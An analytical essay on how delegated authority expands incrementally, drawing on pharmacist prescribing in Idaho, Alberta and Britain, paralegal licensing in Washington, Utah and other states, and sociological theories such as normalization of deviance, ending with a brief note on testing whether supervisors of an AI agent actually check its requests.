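| 2011 | Vaccines from age 12 and fluoride supplements, independently | An agreement for everything else |
| 2015–16 | Also overdose-reversal drugs and epinephrine injectors; vaccines from age six | An agreement for everything else |
| 2017 | Also smoking-cessation drugs, tuberculosis skin tests, and drugs "specifically authorized in rules adopted by the board" | For the board's additions: one of the four tests, federally approved uses only, and no controlled, compounded or biological drugs |
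| 2019 | The named items, and any drug for a condition that meets one of the four tests | Federally approved uses; the board still may not authorize the three excluded kinds of drug |
| 2021 | Any drug for a condition that meets one of the four tests | The board may not authorize controlled drugs |
| 2022 | "Drugs and devices as may be further defined in this chapter" | The board's rules and other laws |
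| 2024 | The same, with a general test for every act of pharmacy practice | No express prohibition; the pharmacist's training; the standard of care |
| 2025 | Drugs for conditions "for which the pharmacist is educationally prepared" | Competence, adequate information, referral when needed, and records |

Some of the biggest changes deleted parts of the law. The Idaho Code's *Practice of Pharmacy* (2019) listed each permitted item and set the minimum age for vaccines at six. The 2021 version omitted the list, the age limit and the requirement to keep to federally approved uses. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1245* (2022) then repealed the section that contained the four tests.

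Idaho's *House Bill No. 527* (2024) changed the test for a pharmacist's act from whether the law permits it to whether the law forbids it. Pharmacists must "independently determine" whether any law or rule expressly prohibits the act, whether it fits their education, training and experience, and whether a reasonable and prudent person with a similar background would do it in a similar setting. The last of these is the standard of care, which courts and boards already apply to physicians. In *BOP Board Chairman Guidance on Navigating Permissibility* (2023), the Idaho Board of Pharmacy had already told pharmacists to ask whether another prudent pharmacist would make the same decision.

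Jennifer Adams, who teaches at Idaho State University, contrasts this with what she calls bright-line regulation. A bright-line law sets one limit for the whole profession, however skilled a particular pharmacist may be, while under a standard of care the limit varies with the individual. The pharmacist is also the first to judge her own limits. The legislature once made that decision for each drug, and then the board did. The main check now comes afterwards, when the board can discipline a pharmacist whose care falls below the standard.

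In 2025 the legislature moved the Idaho Board of Pharmacy's remaining rules into statute, effective July 1. The Idaho Code's *Pharmacist Prescribing* (2025) now sets the conditions for prescribing. Pharmacists no longer need fifteen hours of continuing education a year, but must do enough to stay competent. Pharmacy law in Idaho shrank from about 57,900 words in 2017 to 14,700 in 2025. The Idaho Division of Occupational and Professional Licenses' *June 2025 Idaho State Newsletter* (2025) described the board as the legislature's "testing ground" for new ideas in regulation, while Alex Adams (2026), in *What should be the role of a board of pharmacy?*, credits the board itself with leading the change.

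None of these versions restored a prescribing limit removed by an earlier one. In 2017, the first of the four tests covered conditions that needed no new diagnosis. Adams now describes Idaho's pharmacists as able to "autonomously diagnose and treat" a broad range of conditions.

The evidence that the after-the-fact check works is thin. In 2020, two years after the board's rules took effect, Adams, who was working for the board, reported that nobody had raised a patient safety concern with it. In a later paper, he gives a complaint rate of 1.12% of licence holders over four years and a discipline rate of 0.07%. Elsewhere, 0.47% to 0.55% of pharmacists have a reported disciplinary action or similar sanction. Adams uses the low figure to ask whether pharmacy needs its own board. But discipline would be rare whether pharmacists made few mistakes or the board heard about few of them. A patient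 whose cancer a pharmacist mistook for a sore throat, for example, might never realise the pharmacist had made a mistake, and so never report it.

### Alberta's two tiers

Alberta also gives some pharmacists more authority than others, but its regulator decides in advance who gets it. The province introduced pharmacist prescribing in 2007. In 2021, *Perceptions of Independent Pharmacist Prescribing among Health Authority- and Community-Based Pharmacists* described Alberta as the only Canadian province where pharmacists could prescribe prescription-only drugs without another professional's authorization.

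Every Alberta pharmacist may adapt an existing prescription or prescribe in an emergency. Outside an emergency, starting a patient on a new drug requires "additional prescribing authorization", which pharmacists apply for individually. At the end of 2025, 4,334 pharmacists held it, or 66% of the clinical register, according to the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Additional prescribing authorization matters for safe pharmacy practice in Alberta* (2026).

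The college, which regulates the profession, published those figures in February 2026 because some of the other 34% had found a way around the limit. A pharmacist without the authorization would assess a patient, then ask an authorized colleague elsewhere to prescribe based on that assessment. The authorized pharmacist prescribed without seeing the patient, relying on an assessment by someone who was not allowed to make it.

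The college ruled out prescribing on a colleague's assessment alone. The prescriber may read that assessment, but she must see the patient in person or have an established professional relationship with them, and she must record what she checked herself. Pharmacists also may not routinely use the emergency power as a substitute for authorization. The college urged every pharmacist who works directly with patients to apply for the upper tier, rather than widening the lower one.

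Demand probably adds to the pressure on the limits of pharmacists' authority. About 1.8 million Albertans used clinical pharmacy services in the 2025–26 fiscal year, 88% more than in 2018–19, the Western Standard reported. New prescriptions and renewals accounted for 44% of the cost of those services. The college notes that patients may assume any pharmacist can prescribe.

### Britain's route from a physician's plan to the pharmacy degree

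Britain began with close supervision of pharmacist prescribing and removed it in a few large steps. Pharmacists could first prescribe in 2003, but only within a treatment plan agreed with a physician. From May 2006, those with extra training could independently prescribe any licensed medicine for any condition within their competence, except controlled drugs, which were added in 2012.

British law therefore controlled who could prescribe through training requirements, rather than through a list of minor illnesses like Idaho's. Until 2022 a pharmacist needed at least two years' experience after registration before starting a prescribing course, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Developing scope of practice guidance for new prescribers*. Universities must still check that applicants are ready. In 2021 the regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, added prescribing to the standards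 for the four-year degree and the supervised year that follows it. Nearly all pharmacists who qualify from summer 2026 onwards join the register as independent prescribers.

Pharmacists' right to prescribe has expanded faster than their opportunities to use it. In September 2025, 19,615 pharmacists in England, or 34.4%, were independent prescribers, but England had no national service through which those in community pharmacies could prescribe for the National Health Service. Scotland and Wales had already set up such services. The National Pharmacy Association, which represents pharmacies, reports in a briefing on independent prescribing that 48% of pharmacists in Scotland and 44% in Wales are prescribers.

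*Preparing for pharmacist independent prescribing at scale* draws on 22 interviews about how this gap affects new prescribers. The interviewees worried that pharmacists who cannot prescribe soon after qualifying will lose skill and confidence. Those in hospitals can consult senior colleagues, while many in community pharmacies rely on informal networks. Controls also varied, from short lists of permitted drugs to "unmonitored autonomy". Boots, a large pharmacy chain with an interest in the outcome, funded the work. The interviewees came from pharmacy organizations, universities and the health service, with no separate group of physicians or patients. Their concern about support is still credible, because most of them wanted prescribing to expand. England's 2026/27 contract with community pharmacies provides for a national prescribing service from autumn 2026, about when the first pharmacists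 qualify as prescribers at registration.

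## Why did paralegals gain less authority, and sometimes lose it?

Most paralegals have no licence of their own. A paralegal in a law firm may interview a client, research the law and draft a divorce petition, but a lawyer checks the work, advises the client and is responsible for the result. A few U.S. states and the Canadian province of Ontario now license paralegals to advise clients themselves. Kristy Clairmont, who coordinates a training programme for these licensed paralegals at the University of Arizona, compared them to nurse practitioners when she spoke to Public News Service (2022). But they are far less numerous than nurse practitioners, and Washington, the first state to create such a licence, has stopped issuing it.

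The ban on practising law without a licence keeps other paralegals working under a lawyer. In Utah, for example, the state supreme court's *Rule 14-802* allows only members of the state bar to practise law, apart from listed exceptions. Practising law includes applying the law to someone's particular facts to advise them or draft a document for them. A paralegal may explain to a tenant how evictions work in general, but if she tells him that his landlord's notice is invalid, she is practising law, even if she is right. The definition is about as broad as those in the early medical statutes, so a new legal occupation needs an exception. Legislatures wrote the exceptions for nurses and pharmacists, but state supreme courts, which also oversee the licensing of lawyers, have usually written those for paralegals.

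### Washington's legal technicians

A 2003 study in Washington found that people on low incomes faced more than 85% of their legal problems without a lawyer's help. Supporters of reform proposed a new licence for "limited license legal technicians", who would charge less than lawyers and serve people with moderate incomes. The governors of the Washington State Bar Association voted against the idea in 2006 and 2008, according to Solomon and Smith's Stanford Law School study, *The Surprising Success of Washington State's Limited License Legal Technician Program*. The state supreme court adopted it anyway in June 2012.

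The court made the bar association run the programme. The association both regulates lawyers and represents their interests, and one lawyer told Solomon and Smith that the programme was "supervised by an organization that was officially opposed to doing it". Lawyers also objected that they would be paying to regulate their own competitors. The court responded in its order, "This will not happen," and predicted that fees would cover the association's costs. Justice Susan Owens dissented, partly because the association would have to pay the start-up costs.

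To qualify, a technician needed:

- an associate degree, normally two years of college, with 45 credits of paralegal courses;
- another 15 credits in family law, on a course that professors from the state's three law schools designed;
- 3,000 hours of work under a lawyer;
- passes in three exams, on general paralegal skills, ethics and family law.

Until the end of 2016, paralegals with ten years' experience and a national certificate could skip the general courses and the supervised hours, and most of the early candidates did. The process typically cost about $15,000. Solomon and Smith estimate that a full-time student starting from nothing would have needed about five years. Such a student, starting when the court issued the first licences in 2015, would have finished around the time the court closed the programme.

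Technicians could practise only family law. They could advise clients, prepare and review documents, explain the proceedings and track deadlines. At first they could not negotiate for clients or accompany them to hearings. In 2017 the court widened the list of family-law tasks but refused to add elder law and health law. In May 2019 it voted 5–4 to let technicians negotiate with the other side, sit with clients in court and answer a judge's direct questions. Some of the remaining limits were hard to explain to clients. For example, a technician could help with a trial to establish a parenting plan but not with a trial to change one.

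The limits could also be expensive. One client worked with a technician for about a year to prepare for a divorce trial, then hired a lawyer for the last five weeks because only a lawyer could present her case. She owed the technician $5,000 and the lawyer $28,000.

### The 2020 closure

Fewer than 40 technicians were active by May 2020, according to ABA Journal's *Washington Supreme Court sunsets limited license program for nonlawyers*. Daily Journal's *California watches Washington state end nonlawyer licensing* (2020) reported that the bar association told the court the licence had cost it almost $1.4 million more than it had brought in. The board that oversaw the technicians had just asked the court to add two practice areas, one for state administrative law and one for eviction and debt, and to halve the supervised hours. The association's treasurer wrote to the justices in May objecting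 to lawyers' "continued subsidization" of the programme.

On June 4 the court voted to give technicians already in training about a year to finish and to admit no new ones after that. It rejected the new practice areas at the same meeting. The majority explained in one sentence of the letter announcing the decision (Stephens, 2020, *Washington Supreme Court Votes to Sunset the Limited License Legal Technicians Program*) that the programme cost too much to sustain and that too few people were interested.

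Justice Barbara Madsen, who had been chief justice when the court created the licence, sent her own letter the next day. She wrote that the programme took less than 1% of the association's budget. Existing technicians would keep their licences, and nobody had estimated how much closing the programme to others would save. Her main complaint was that the court had not consulted technicians, lawyers or the public. The court, the bar and the public had spent years working out the rules for an independent profession, which "this court erased in an afternoon". *As Wash. Ends Access Program, Advocates Fear Ripple Effect* (Cueto, 2020) quotes the technicians' board chair, Steve Crossland: "I was surprised that it happened that quickly."

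The majority's argument about cost was stronger than Madsen acknowledged. Solomon and Smith put the subsidy at only $7 per lawyer per year, but the court had promised lawyers in 2012 that they would not have to pay one. The technicians' board expected fees to cover all costs by 2029, assuming the court approved both new practice areas and the shorter training.

The claim that few people were interested is weaker, because more than 200 people were in training, although over 150 of them were still taking the general courses and some would probably have dropped out. The decision also halted a full evaluation by the National Center for State Courts, a research body, whose preliminary report in 2017 had been favourable.

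Solomon and Smith attribute the outcome largely to a change of judges. Two justices who had voted for the 2019 expansion retired, and their replacements faced elections within months. Candidates for the court depend on lawyers for campaign contributions. Solomon and Smith say the vote was 5–4 and the new justices decided it. But ABA Journal reported only two dissenters, Madsen and Chief Justice Stephens. If that is right, the court would still have closed the programme had both retired justices stayed and voted to keep it. An elected court had also created the licence against the bar's wishes, so elections cannot be the whole explanation.

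Much of the harm fell on people already in training. Bloomberg Law's *Sunset for Washington Access to Justice Program Stuns Students* (2020) reports that Stacy Davis, a former dental hygienist, had been studying for two years and was nearly $30,000 in debt when she learned she could not finish by the deadline. To help those in training, the court cut the supervised hours to 1,500 in July 2020, the reduction the board had wanted for future applicants. Washington State Bar Association's *Decision to Sunset LLLT Program* records that the court later moved the final deadline to July 2023. In September 2025 the board was still meeting and existing technicians could still practise, but the state was issuing no new licences.

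### Ontario, Arizona and Utah

Ontario has licensed independent paralegals since 2007. They may practise only in certain areas of law, but Solomon and Smith report that within those areas they can do essentially everything a lawyer can, including conduct trials. Washington limited both the area of law and the tasks within it, so clients there could need a lawyer halfway through a case, which would usually not happen in Ontario.

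Arizona's legal paraprofessionals have similar authority. They can start a case, file motions and represent a client in court without a lawyer's supervision. They need a separate licence for each practice area: family law, limited civil cases, administrative law, and minor criminal cases that carry no jail term. In 2024, Arizona added juvenile dependency, which concerns children whom the state may remove from their parents. According to *Assessing Arizona's Legal Paraprofessionals 2024 Survey*, the state issued ten licences in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 25 in each of the next two years, a total of 79.

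Arizona's rules list what paraprofessionals may not do, such as divide a business in a divorce or stay on a case after an appeal. Idaho's pharmacy law has taken a similar approach since 2024. This approach lets practitioners take on unforeseen tasks without waiting for a rule change.

Utah's licensed paralegal practitioners may perform only listed tasks in family law, eviction and debt collection. There were eleven of them after the programme's first year (Wayment, *Please Welcome the New Utah Licensed Paralegal Practitioners*, 2021). By February 2026, a committee studying the licence for the state supreme court was calling its growth "stagnant" (Utah Supreme Court, *Full Committee Meeting*, 2026).

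The committee's main complaint about scope was that Utah's practitioners have to work from approved forms, a restriction the court adopted to reassure lawyers. Family cases often need wording that no form contains. According to minutes in the Utah Supreme Court's *LPP Workgroup Meeting* (2026), opponents now argue that practitioners who alter a form exceed their authority. The client then has to pay to resolve that dispute before the court reaches the underlying one. In April 2026 the committee's working group agreed that Utah should drop the forms requirement, let practitioners do more family law work and stop issuing new eviction and debt licences. The roughly five people who hold those licences would keep them.

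The table compares the states' rules in 2025 and 2026. It draws on the Utah committee's research and on *Allied Legal Professionals*, an overview by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver.

| State | Areas of law | Representation in court | Lawyer must supervise | Experience that can replace a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (no new licences) | Family | Sit with the client and answer the judge's questions | No | Option ended in 2016 |
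| Arizona | Family, limited civil, minor criminal, administrative, juvenile, probate | Full | No | 7 years |
| Utah | Family, eviction, debt | Limited | No | Option has ended |
| Colorado | Family | Limited, recently widened | No | 3 years |
| Oregon | Family, landlord–tenant | Limited | No | 5 years |
| Minnesota | Family, landlord–tenant, debt, expungement, some probate and administrative law | Full | Yes | 5 years |

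Minnesota and New Hampshire kept supervision but let paraprofessionals do more in court. Paraprofessionals there may represent clients as fully as a lawyer can, without the supervising lawyer in the room. Minnesota has made its pilot permanent, while New Hampshire's is still a pilot. In early 2026, Michigan was testing a programme, and Texas had planned one but not launched it.

### Utah's legal services sandbox

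In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court also opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator waives specific rules for a limited time. The sandbox let organizations propose their own arrangements, whereas a new licence authorizes one occupation. For example, a company could apply to have non-lawyers own part of a law firm, or a charity could apply to have trained staff give legal advice. A new Office of Legal Services Innovation vetted applicants, then monitored data and complaints for signs of harm.

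The court gave the trial two years, then in May 2021 extended it to seven to allow more time for results to appear (Cornett and Bednarz, 2025, *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*). The trial will end in August 2027 unless the court renews it. Cornett and Bednarz work for IAALS, which designed the model that Utah largely followed, so IAALS is partly evaluating its own idea.

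The sandbox has since narrowed. IAALS had proposed a regulator independent of the profession, but the Utah State Bar now houses the office. In 2026 the Utah State Bar's *Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation Customer Feedback Form* listed seven participating organizations. In its February report, the committee was disappointed that some companies from outside Utah had used the sandbox for marketing without showing that they helped people in the state. It also said that vetting and monitoring needed far more staff and money than a small office had, and that no firm with non-lawyer owners had measurably improved access to legal help. The committee thought this lack of improvement had probably led the court to move away from non-lawyer ownership.

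Rule changes then made the sandbox less attractive to investors. The regulators never approved a service that worked without any lawyer, although Utah's separate AI office has gone further with prescription renewals. The committee still favours allowing up to 49% non-lawyer ownership, but would replace most advance vetting with registration and reporting.

The most promising surviving programmes may be two that train "community justice advocates", people such as social workers who give free advice on a few subjects. Under the committee's proposed rules, advocates would need a high-school equivalency diploma, six months' relevant experience and an approved course. They could help someone understand an eviction notice, prepare documents and negotiate, but could not act as that person's representative. Alaska and Arizona have similar programmes. By March 2026 the District of Columbia had issued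 an order and rules for one, after diverting resources from its study of a paralegal licence.

### Why the licences have grown slowly

A lack of evidence about outcomes seems to have mattered least, since courts have both extended and withdrawn authority without good data on clients. Justice Steven González, dissenting from Washington's 2019 expansion, objected that the court was widening technicians' role without evidence of success. The court then closed the programme without waiting for the evaluation it had authorized. Colorado widened its practitioners' role in court when its own comprehensive evaluation had only just begun.

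Training is a more plausible obstacle, although the number of hours probably isn't the main problem. Utah requires 1,500 supervised hours, half of Washington's original figure, and its programme still stalled. Wisconsin requires far more hours before nurse practitioners can practise independently, and people still enter that profession. The qualifications needed to enter the programme may matter more. Arizona, Colorado, Minnesota and Oregon, which the Utah committee regards as successful, all let experienced paralegals qualify without the usual degree. Utah once accepted seven years' experience, but it let that option lapse. Almost all its first practitioners had qualified that way, according to minutes in the Utah Supreme Court's *LPP Workgroup Meeting* (2025).

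Opposition from lawyers hurt Washington's programme. The bar association refused to host the family-law course online, which would have earned it at least $15,000 a year, and refused to set up a fund for donations. Some lawyers would not certify their paralegals' hours. Physicians resisted nurse practitioners too, but nurses had their own licensing boards and could ask a legislature to overrule the physicians. Washington's technicians could turn only to the court. When legislators took up the closed licence in 2025, they drafted a memorial, a formal request to the justices.

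Control by a court does not always hold an occupation back. Arizona's paraprofessionals have more authority than Washington's ever did. In Ontario, the Law Society regulates both lawyers and paralegals, and paralegals can conduct trials. Judges can also push for expansion, because people without lawyers take up much of their time. One Washington judge told Solomon and Smith that a technician's help could shorten a trial by about a third. In Colorado, judges' frustration with the limits on representation helped persuade the state to relax them. Court control allowed Washington to end its programme abruptly, but it does not explain why Arizona, with much looser limits, had issued only 79 licences after four years.

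The lack of a large employer or insurer seems to explain those small numbers better. Nurse practitioners had the Department of Veterans Affairs and pharmacists had the large chains, but most clients of licensed paralegals pay their own fees. Lindsey Brandt, a Utah practitioner, told the working group that she and her colleagues have to charge more than $200 an hour to match what firms bill for paralegals, and that she has no low-income clients. A paralegal at a big firm may gain little financially by going independent. John Seegrist, another practitioner, said that people with debt or eviction problems often have no money for legal help. At the most recent exams, nobody took the debt paper and one person took the landlord–tenant paper.

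Solomon and Smith argue that more practice areas would have made Washington's licence sustainable. But one of the two areas the board proposed was eviction and debt, and Utah's exam figures suggest that few technicians would have made a living from it. Administrative law looks more promising, since Washington's hearings office received about 50,000 requests a year and its chief judge supported the idea.

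Publicity may explain part of the difference between states. Colorado attributes its growth to sustained marketing, whereas Washington's board had $3,000 for all its outreach. Still, the comparisons mostly support the explanation that few people take up the licence without a large payer, and a court can then close it with little political backlash. Ontario fits this explanation less well, because its paralegals' clients also generally pay their own fees. Ontario paralegals' broader authority in court may make their service worth more to those clients.

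## What makes delegated authority widen one step at a time?

One reason authority widens is demand from large employers and insurers, which nurse practitioners and pharmacists had and licensed paralegals lacked. Sociologists have mostly looked inside the workplace, where delegates often take on tasks before the law allows it. Other researchers have studied shortages, emergencies, neighbouring states and campaign money. Most expansions probably had several of these causes, but different evidence would count against each explanation.

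### Learning the work on the job

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professions as competitors for control over kinds of work. They compete in law, public opinion and the workplace, and the boundaries between them are much less clear in the workplace than in law. One reason is that people who work beside another profession pick up a practical version of its knowledge, which Abbott called workplace assimilation. Once a nurse can do part of a physician's job, having her do it is often convenient for both of them.

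Johannessen (2018), in *Workplace assimilation and professional jurisdiction*, observed that nurses at an emergency primary care clinic in Norway learned by doing work like a physician's, talking to colleagues and using medical reference works. They also compared their assessments with the physicians' in the patient's record.

There is a similar pattern in the United States, where a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), which lobbies for physicians, found that 35% of nurse practitioners had changed specialty at least once, typically without completing formal training in the new one. Those who switched often relied on physicians to learn the new work. The AMA concludes that states should keep physician supervision, but the survey could also suggest that nurse practitioners need it mainly while they are learning.

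Abbott's theory helps explain why authority widens in steps. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) applied it to 124 publications. Two professions rarely have equal and full control of the same task, so most disputes end in a partial settlement. The established profession may keep control of the knowledge while another does the work, which roughly describes nurses following a physician's protocol. Or the two may divide the task, as in Britain, where a physician made the diagnosis and a nurse or pharmacist then prescribed within an agreed plan. Either settlement gives the newer profession experience it can cite when it asks for more authority.

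In some places, nurses who have worked beside physicians for years do no more medical work than newcomers. This is evidence against workplace assimilation, and it means that learning the work cannot be enough on its own.

### Bargaining over who does what

Another sociologist, Anselm Strauss, studied hospitals in the early 1960s and described the give-and-take among their staff in *Healing by negotiation* (1964). His theory of "negotiated order" holds that formal rules determine only some of who does what. Staff work out the rest among themselves every day, and they quote, stretch or ignore the rules as it suits them.

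Liberati, in *Separating, replacing, intersecting*, compared three wards of one Italian hospital between February 2014 and April 2015. The same laws applied to all three, but the nurses' authority in practice differed greatly:

- On the neurology ward, nurses stayed out of treatment decisions. When a nurse in training thought an order looked like a mistake, a senior nurse advised her to follow it or ask the doctor who wrote it.
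- On the neurosurgery ward, surgeons spent most of their shifts in the operating rooms. Some nurses routinely prescribed basic drugs, removed stitches and decided when to consult other specialists. These tasks were outside their formal role, but the surgeons expected them to do them.
- In intensive care, nurses and doctors discussed scans together and checked each other's work.

Liberati points to a combination of conditions to explain why nurses took on medical work on the neurosurgery ward and in intensive care. Patients in both places were often unconscious and could deteriorate quickly, so nurses could not always wait for a doctor to decide. Intensive care nurses also felt that they and the doctors were both concerned with the whole patient. An earlier study by Allen had suggested that nurses take on medical work when doctors are absent, which fits the neurosurgery ward but not intensive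 care, where doctors were always present.

These informal arrangements can become permanent. Liberati borrows the term "sedimentation" for the way people come to take the result of past bargaining for granted and stop negotiating over it. If surgeons already expect nurses to prescribe basic drugs, the next discussion will be about other drugs.

The three wards did not all divide the work in the same way, which is consistent with Strauss's theory. But the neurology nurses kept to their formal role, so bargaining does not always widen authority. Liberati compared wards rather than following one over many years, so the study cannot show how the neurosurgery nurses came to do so much.

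### Shortages and costs

*Dynamic professional boundaries in the health care workforce* (Nancarrow and Borthwick, 2005) describes four directions in which health occupations change. An occupation can diversify into new work or specialize within its existing work. It can also take over tasks from an occupation of similar standing (horizontal substitution) or from one with more training and power (vertical substitution). Nurse prescribing is vertical substitution, and it appeals to governments and employers when physicians are scarce or expensive.

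Sometimes the people higher up also want to be rid of the work. *The Shape of General Hospital Nursing*, a thesis on British nursing, describes how nursing leaders who had once insisted that routine care was central to the job came to call it low-skilled work that others could safely do. This suited the government, which wanted to economize on skilled staff at the time.

Kroezen and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that the pursuit of efficiency seemed to lead to broader prescribing rights for nurses than a shortage of physicians did. In Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Sweden and the United States, the main reasons for letting nurses prescribe included a shortage of physicians and their workload. In Britain and Ireland, the aims were more often quicker access to medicines and better use of nurses' skills. British nurse prescribers could treat any condition within their competence, while Sweden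 allowed only district nurses and nurses in elderly care to prescribe, for 60 conditions. A government that wants nurses to fill a gap can define that gap narrowly, but one that wants an efficient service has less reason to restrict them. This pattern is only suggestive, because just seven countries had introduced nurse prescribing.

Wider authority may do little to end a staff shortage, so the same shortage can be used to argue for the next expansion. *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, found that employers advertised more jobs for nurse practitioners after states removed physician oversight. Nurse practitioners' earnings rose, but their employment rose only mildly because their supply could not grow quickly.

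The shortage explanation would be weaker if places with many physicians widened nurses' authority as early as places with few. Washington closed its paralegal licence despite a severe shortage of affordable legal help, so shortages can't be the whole explanation.

### Supervision that becomes a formality

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often keep a formal procedure because outsiders expect it, even when it has little connection with the work. Physician supervision can become such a procedure because a physician can sign an agreement and collect a fee but have little reason to look at patients' records.

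In *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* (2019), Martin and Alexander surveyed 8,701 nurses with advanced degrees, mostly nurse practitioners, in 29 states that restricted at least one type of advanced nursing. Only half of those who answered spoke to their supervising physician in person at least once a month, and 57% said the physician reviewed medical records. One in five said they or their employer paid a fee for the collaborative practice agreement. Nurses who paid out of pocket to maintain an agreement typically paid $500 a month.

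Supervision seems even looser in North Carolina. A survey of 1,486 nurse practitioners there, described in JUCM's *NPs Have Little Interaction With Supervising Physicians*, found that 45% had a supervising physician who never reviewed their notes or care plans. Over the previous six months, 35% had never been at the same site as their supervising physician.

Weak supervision can become an argument for abolishing supervision. The John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank that favours looser regulation, points out that the state requires only two meetings a year and asks why supervision agreements are needed at all. Physicians who neglect supervision can therefore strengthen the case for nurse practitioners' independence without anyone checking how well the nurse practitioners perform.

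But supervision is not always a formality. According to the AMA's *Survey Insights*, 95% of more than 500 nurse practitioners worked in a physician-led team. Martin and Alexander found that 94% of nurses had discussed at least one case with a physician colleague in the past month, and a third said that their agreement significantly restricted their care of patients. Nurses may therefore consult physicians readily even where formal review has lapsed. Both surveys found widespread contact, although the AMA opposes independent practice and the council of nursing boards that ran the other survey supports it. A state dropping the requirement would be a good test, because nurse practitioners' work should hardly change if supervision had been a formality.

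### Emergencies and imitation

Emergencies let governments grant authority without the usual debate. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments expand in a crisis and do not fully shrink back afterwards, which he compared to a ratchet. People get used to the new arrangement, and those who gain from it organize to keep it. Pharmacists' authority to give COVID-19 and flu vaccines fits this pattern well, because the federal government extended it long after the emergency ended and a pharmacists' association took credit for the latest extension.

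The extensions did not cover other childhood vaccines, so not every emergency permission was extended. Counting only Massachusetts and New York, which changed their nurse practitioner laws after relaxing them in the emergency, would exaggerate the effect of emergencies. A fair test would count every emergency permission and see how many became permanent. If most expired on schedule, emergencies would matter much less than these examples suggest.

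States also copy one another. The political scientist Jack Walker argued in 1969 that American states take cues from other states when adopting laws. When one state expands a profession's authority, legislators elsewhere have a law to copy and some reassurance that it did no serious harm. Pharmacist vaccination spread from Washington to 41 states in about ten years. National bodies can speed up copying by recommending one model. According to Becker's, the National Academy of Medicine and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing both recommend full practice authority.

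States may also compete for staff. Farhat (2026) reported in *Strict regulations on nurses with advanced degrees and training* that strict rules lead some nurses to move across state lines. A state that keeps physician supervision may lose nurse practitioners to a neighbour that has dropped it, which gives its legislators a reason to do the same.

It is hard to prove that states copy each other's laws, because neighbouring states often have the same problems. The states that granted full practice authority in the 2010s, for example, all faced the same federal insurance reform and received the same advice from the Institute of Medicine. If states with similar physician shortages were equally likely to change their laws whether or not their neighbours had, copying would explain little of the spread.

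### Lobbying

*The Demand for Healthcare Regulation* (McMichael, 2017) compared political spending in state elections with the laws on nurse practitioners and physician assistants. States were more likely to keep their restrictions when physicians' groups spent more, and more likely to loosen them when hospitals' groups spent more. Spending by nurses' groups had a smaller effect.

Hospitals employ nurse practitioners and gain from using them more flexibly, so nurses had a wealthy ally. Lobbying also helps explain why authority widens in steps. When neither side can win outright, legislators can compromise, as with Wisconsin's supervised hours.

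Spending and laws are correlated, but it is less certain which causes which. McMichael interprets the results as groups spending to get the laws they want, but groups may also spend more where they already expect to win. Evidence that spending rose only after legislators had made up their minds would weaken the lobbying explanation. Lobbying also doesn't explain some decisions. Washington's supreme court created its paralegal licence even though the bar association, the best-organized group involved, opposed it.

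### Earned trust and the normalization of deviance

None of these mechanisms requires anyone to find out whether the delegate does the work well. Sometimes people do find out and reduce supervision because the results justify it, which is earned trust. In other cases, supervision erodes when people stop checking or start breaking a rule, and carry on because nothing bad seems to happen.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a version of this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. The shuttles came back safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On a cold morning in January 1986, the seals failed, Challenger broke apart, and seven astronauts died. Vaughan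 found that the people involved had largely followed NASA's review procedures, and that those reviews had helped make the departure from the design standard seem normal.

People often use the term "normalization" more broadly, for rule-breaking that becomes ordinary because it causes no visible harm. This may be happening in Florida, where the law lets nurse practitioners work independently only in primary care. A study of 328 nurse practitioners' practices there, reported by JUCM, found that only 39% provided primary care and 59% worked in other clinical fields. The researchers, quoted in AMA's *With expanded scope, where do NPs practice?*, concluded that many were outside the legal scope and called for stricter enforcement. The figures show where nurse practitioners work, but not whether they think they are breaking a rule or whether patients were harmed. The example would be clearer if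 nurse practitioners knew about the limit and considered it normal to ignore it.

Rule-breaking can also lead to a change in the law. Kroezen and colleagues found that one of the main reasons for legalizing nurse prescribing in the Netherlands was that nurses were already prescribing illegally. Legalization lets a government set training requirements and keep a register, so it may make an existing practice safer. But a common practice isn't necessarily safe, and the Dutch plan dealt with this partly by limiting independent prescribing by nurse specialists to an experimental period of up to five years.

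A lack of visible harm is weak evidence of safety when harm is rare. A delegate who causes serious harm in one case out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 cases without causing any. A supervisor who relaxes after 100 good cases has therefore learned little about the risk of serious harm, though he may have learned a good deal about common mistakes.

Several kinds of evidence can help to distinguish earned trust from erosion.

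| Evidence | If trust was earned | If supervision eroded |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate errors placed among requests for approval | The supervisor catches most of them | The supervisor approves many of them |
| Independent checks on a sample of finished work | Results were good before supervision fell | Nobody checked, or the results were poor |
| Who receives less supervision | Delegates with better results | Delegates whose supervisors are busy or far away |
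| What happens after a bad result | Supervision increases | People decide that the result was acceptable |
| When someone set the standard for reducing supervision | Before the results came in | Afterwards, to fit what people were already doing |

A nurse on the neurosurgery ward Liberati studied complained that most surgeons never checked the nurses' work, and admitted being tempted to tell one something senseless to see if he noticed. The same test could show whether a programmer reads an AI agent's requests or approves them out of habit.

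Nurse practitioners in one study had probably earned some of the reduction in their supervision, but clearly not all of it. *An Assessment of Physician Supervision of Nurse Practitioners* (Rudner and Kung, 2017) found that those with more experience had fewer records reviewed and had to consult physicians about fewer patients, which is consistent with earned trust if experience is a fair guide to skill. But some nurse practitioners with no experience had no physician oversight, while some with more than 20 years' experience had a great deal. Men also had fewer records reviewed than women, which is hard to explain by competence.

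### How small steps add up

Even a careful reviewer can approve a large increase in risk without meaning to. Suppose a reviewer accepts any request that adds at most 5% to the *current* risk, and each request adds exactly 5%. Ten approvals raise the risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), an increase the reviewer might well have refused in a single request.

A permission ceiling is a limit set at the start that later grants of authority must not exceed. If the reviewer had set one at 20% above the original risk, she would have refused the fourth request.

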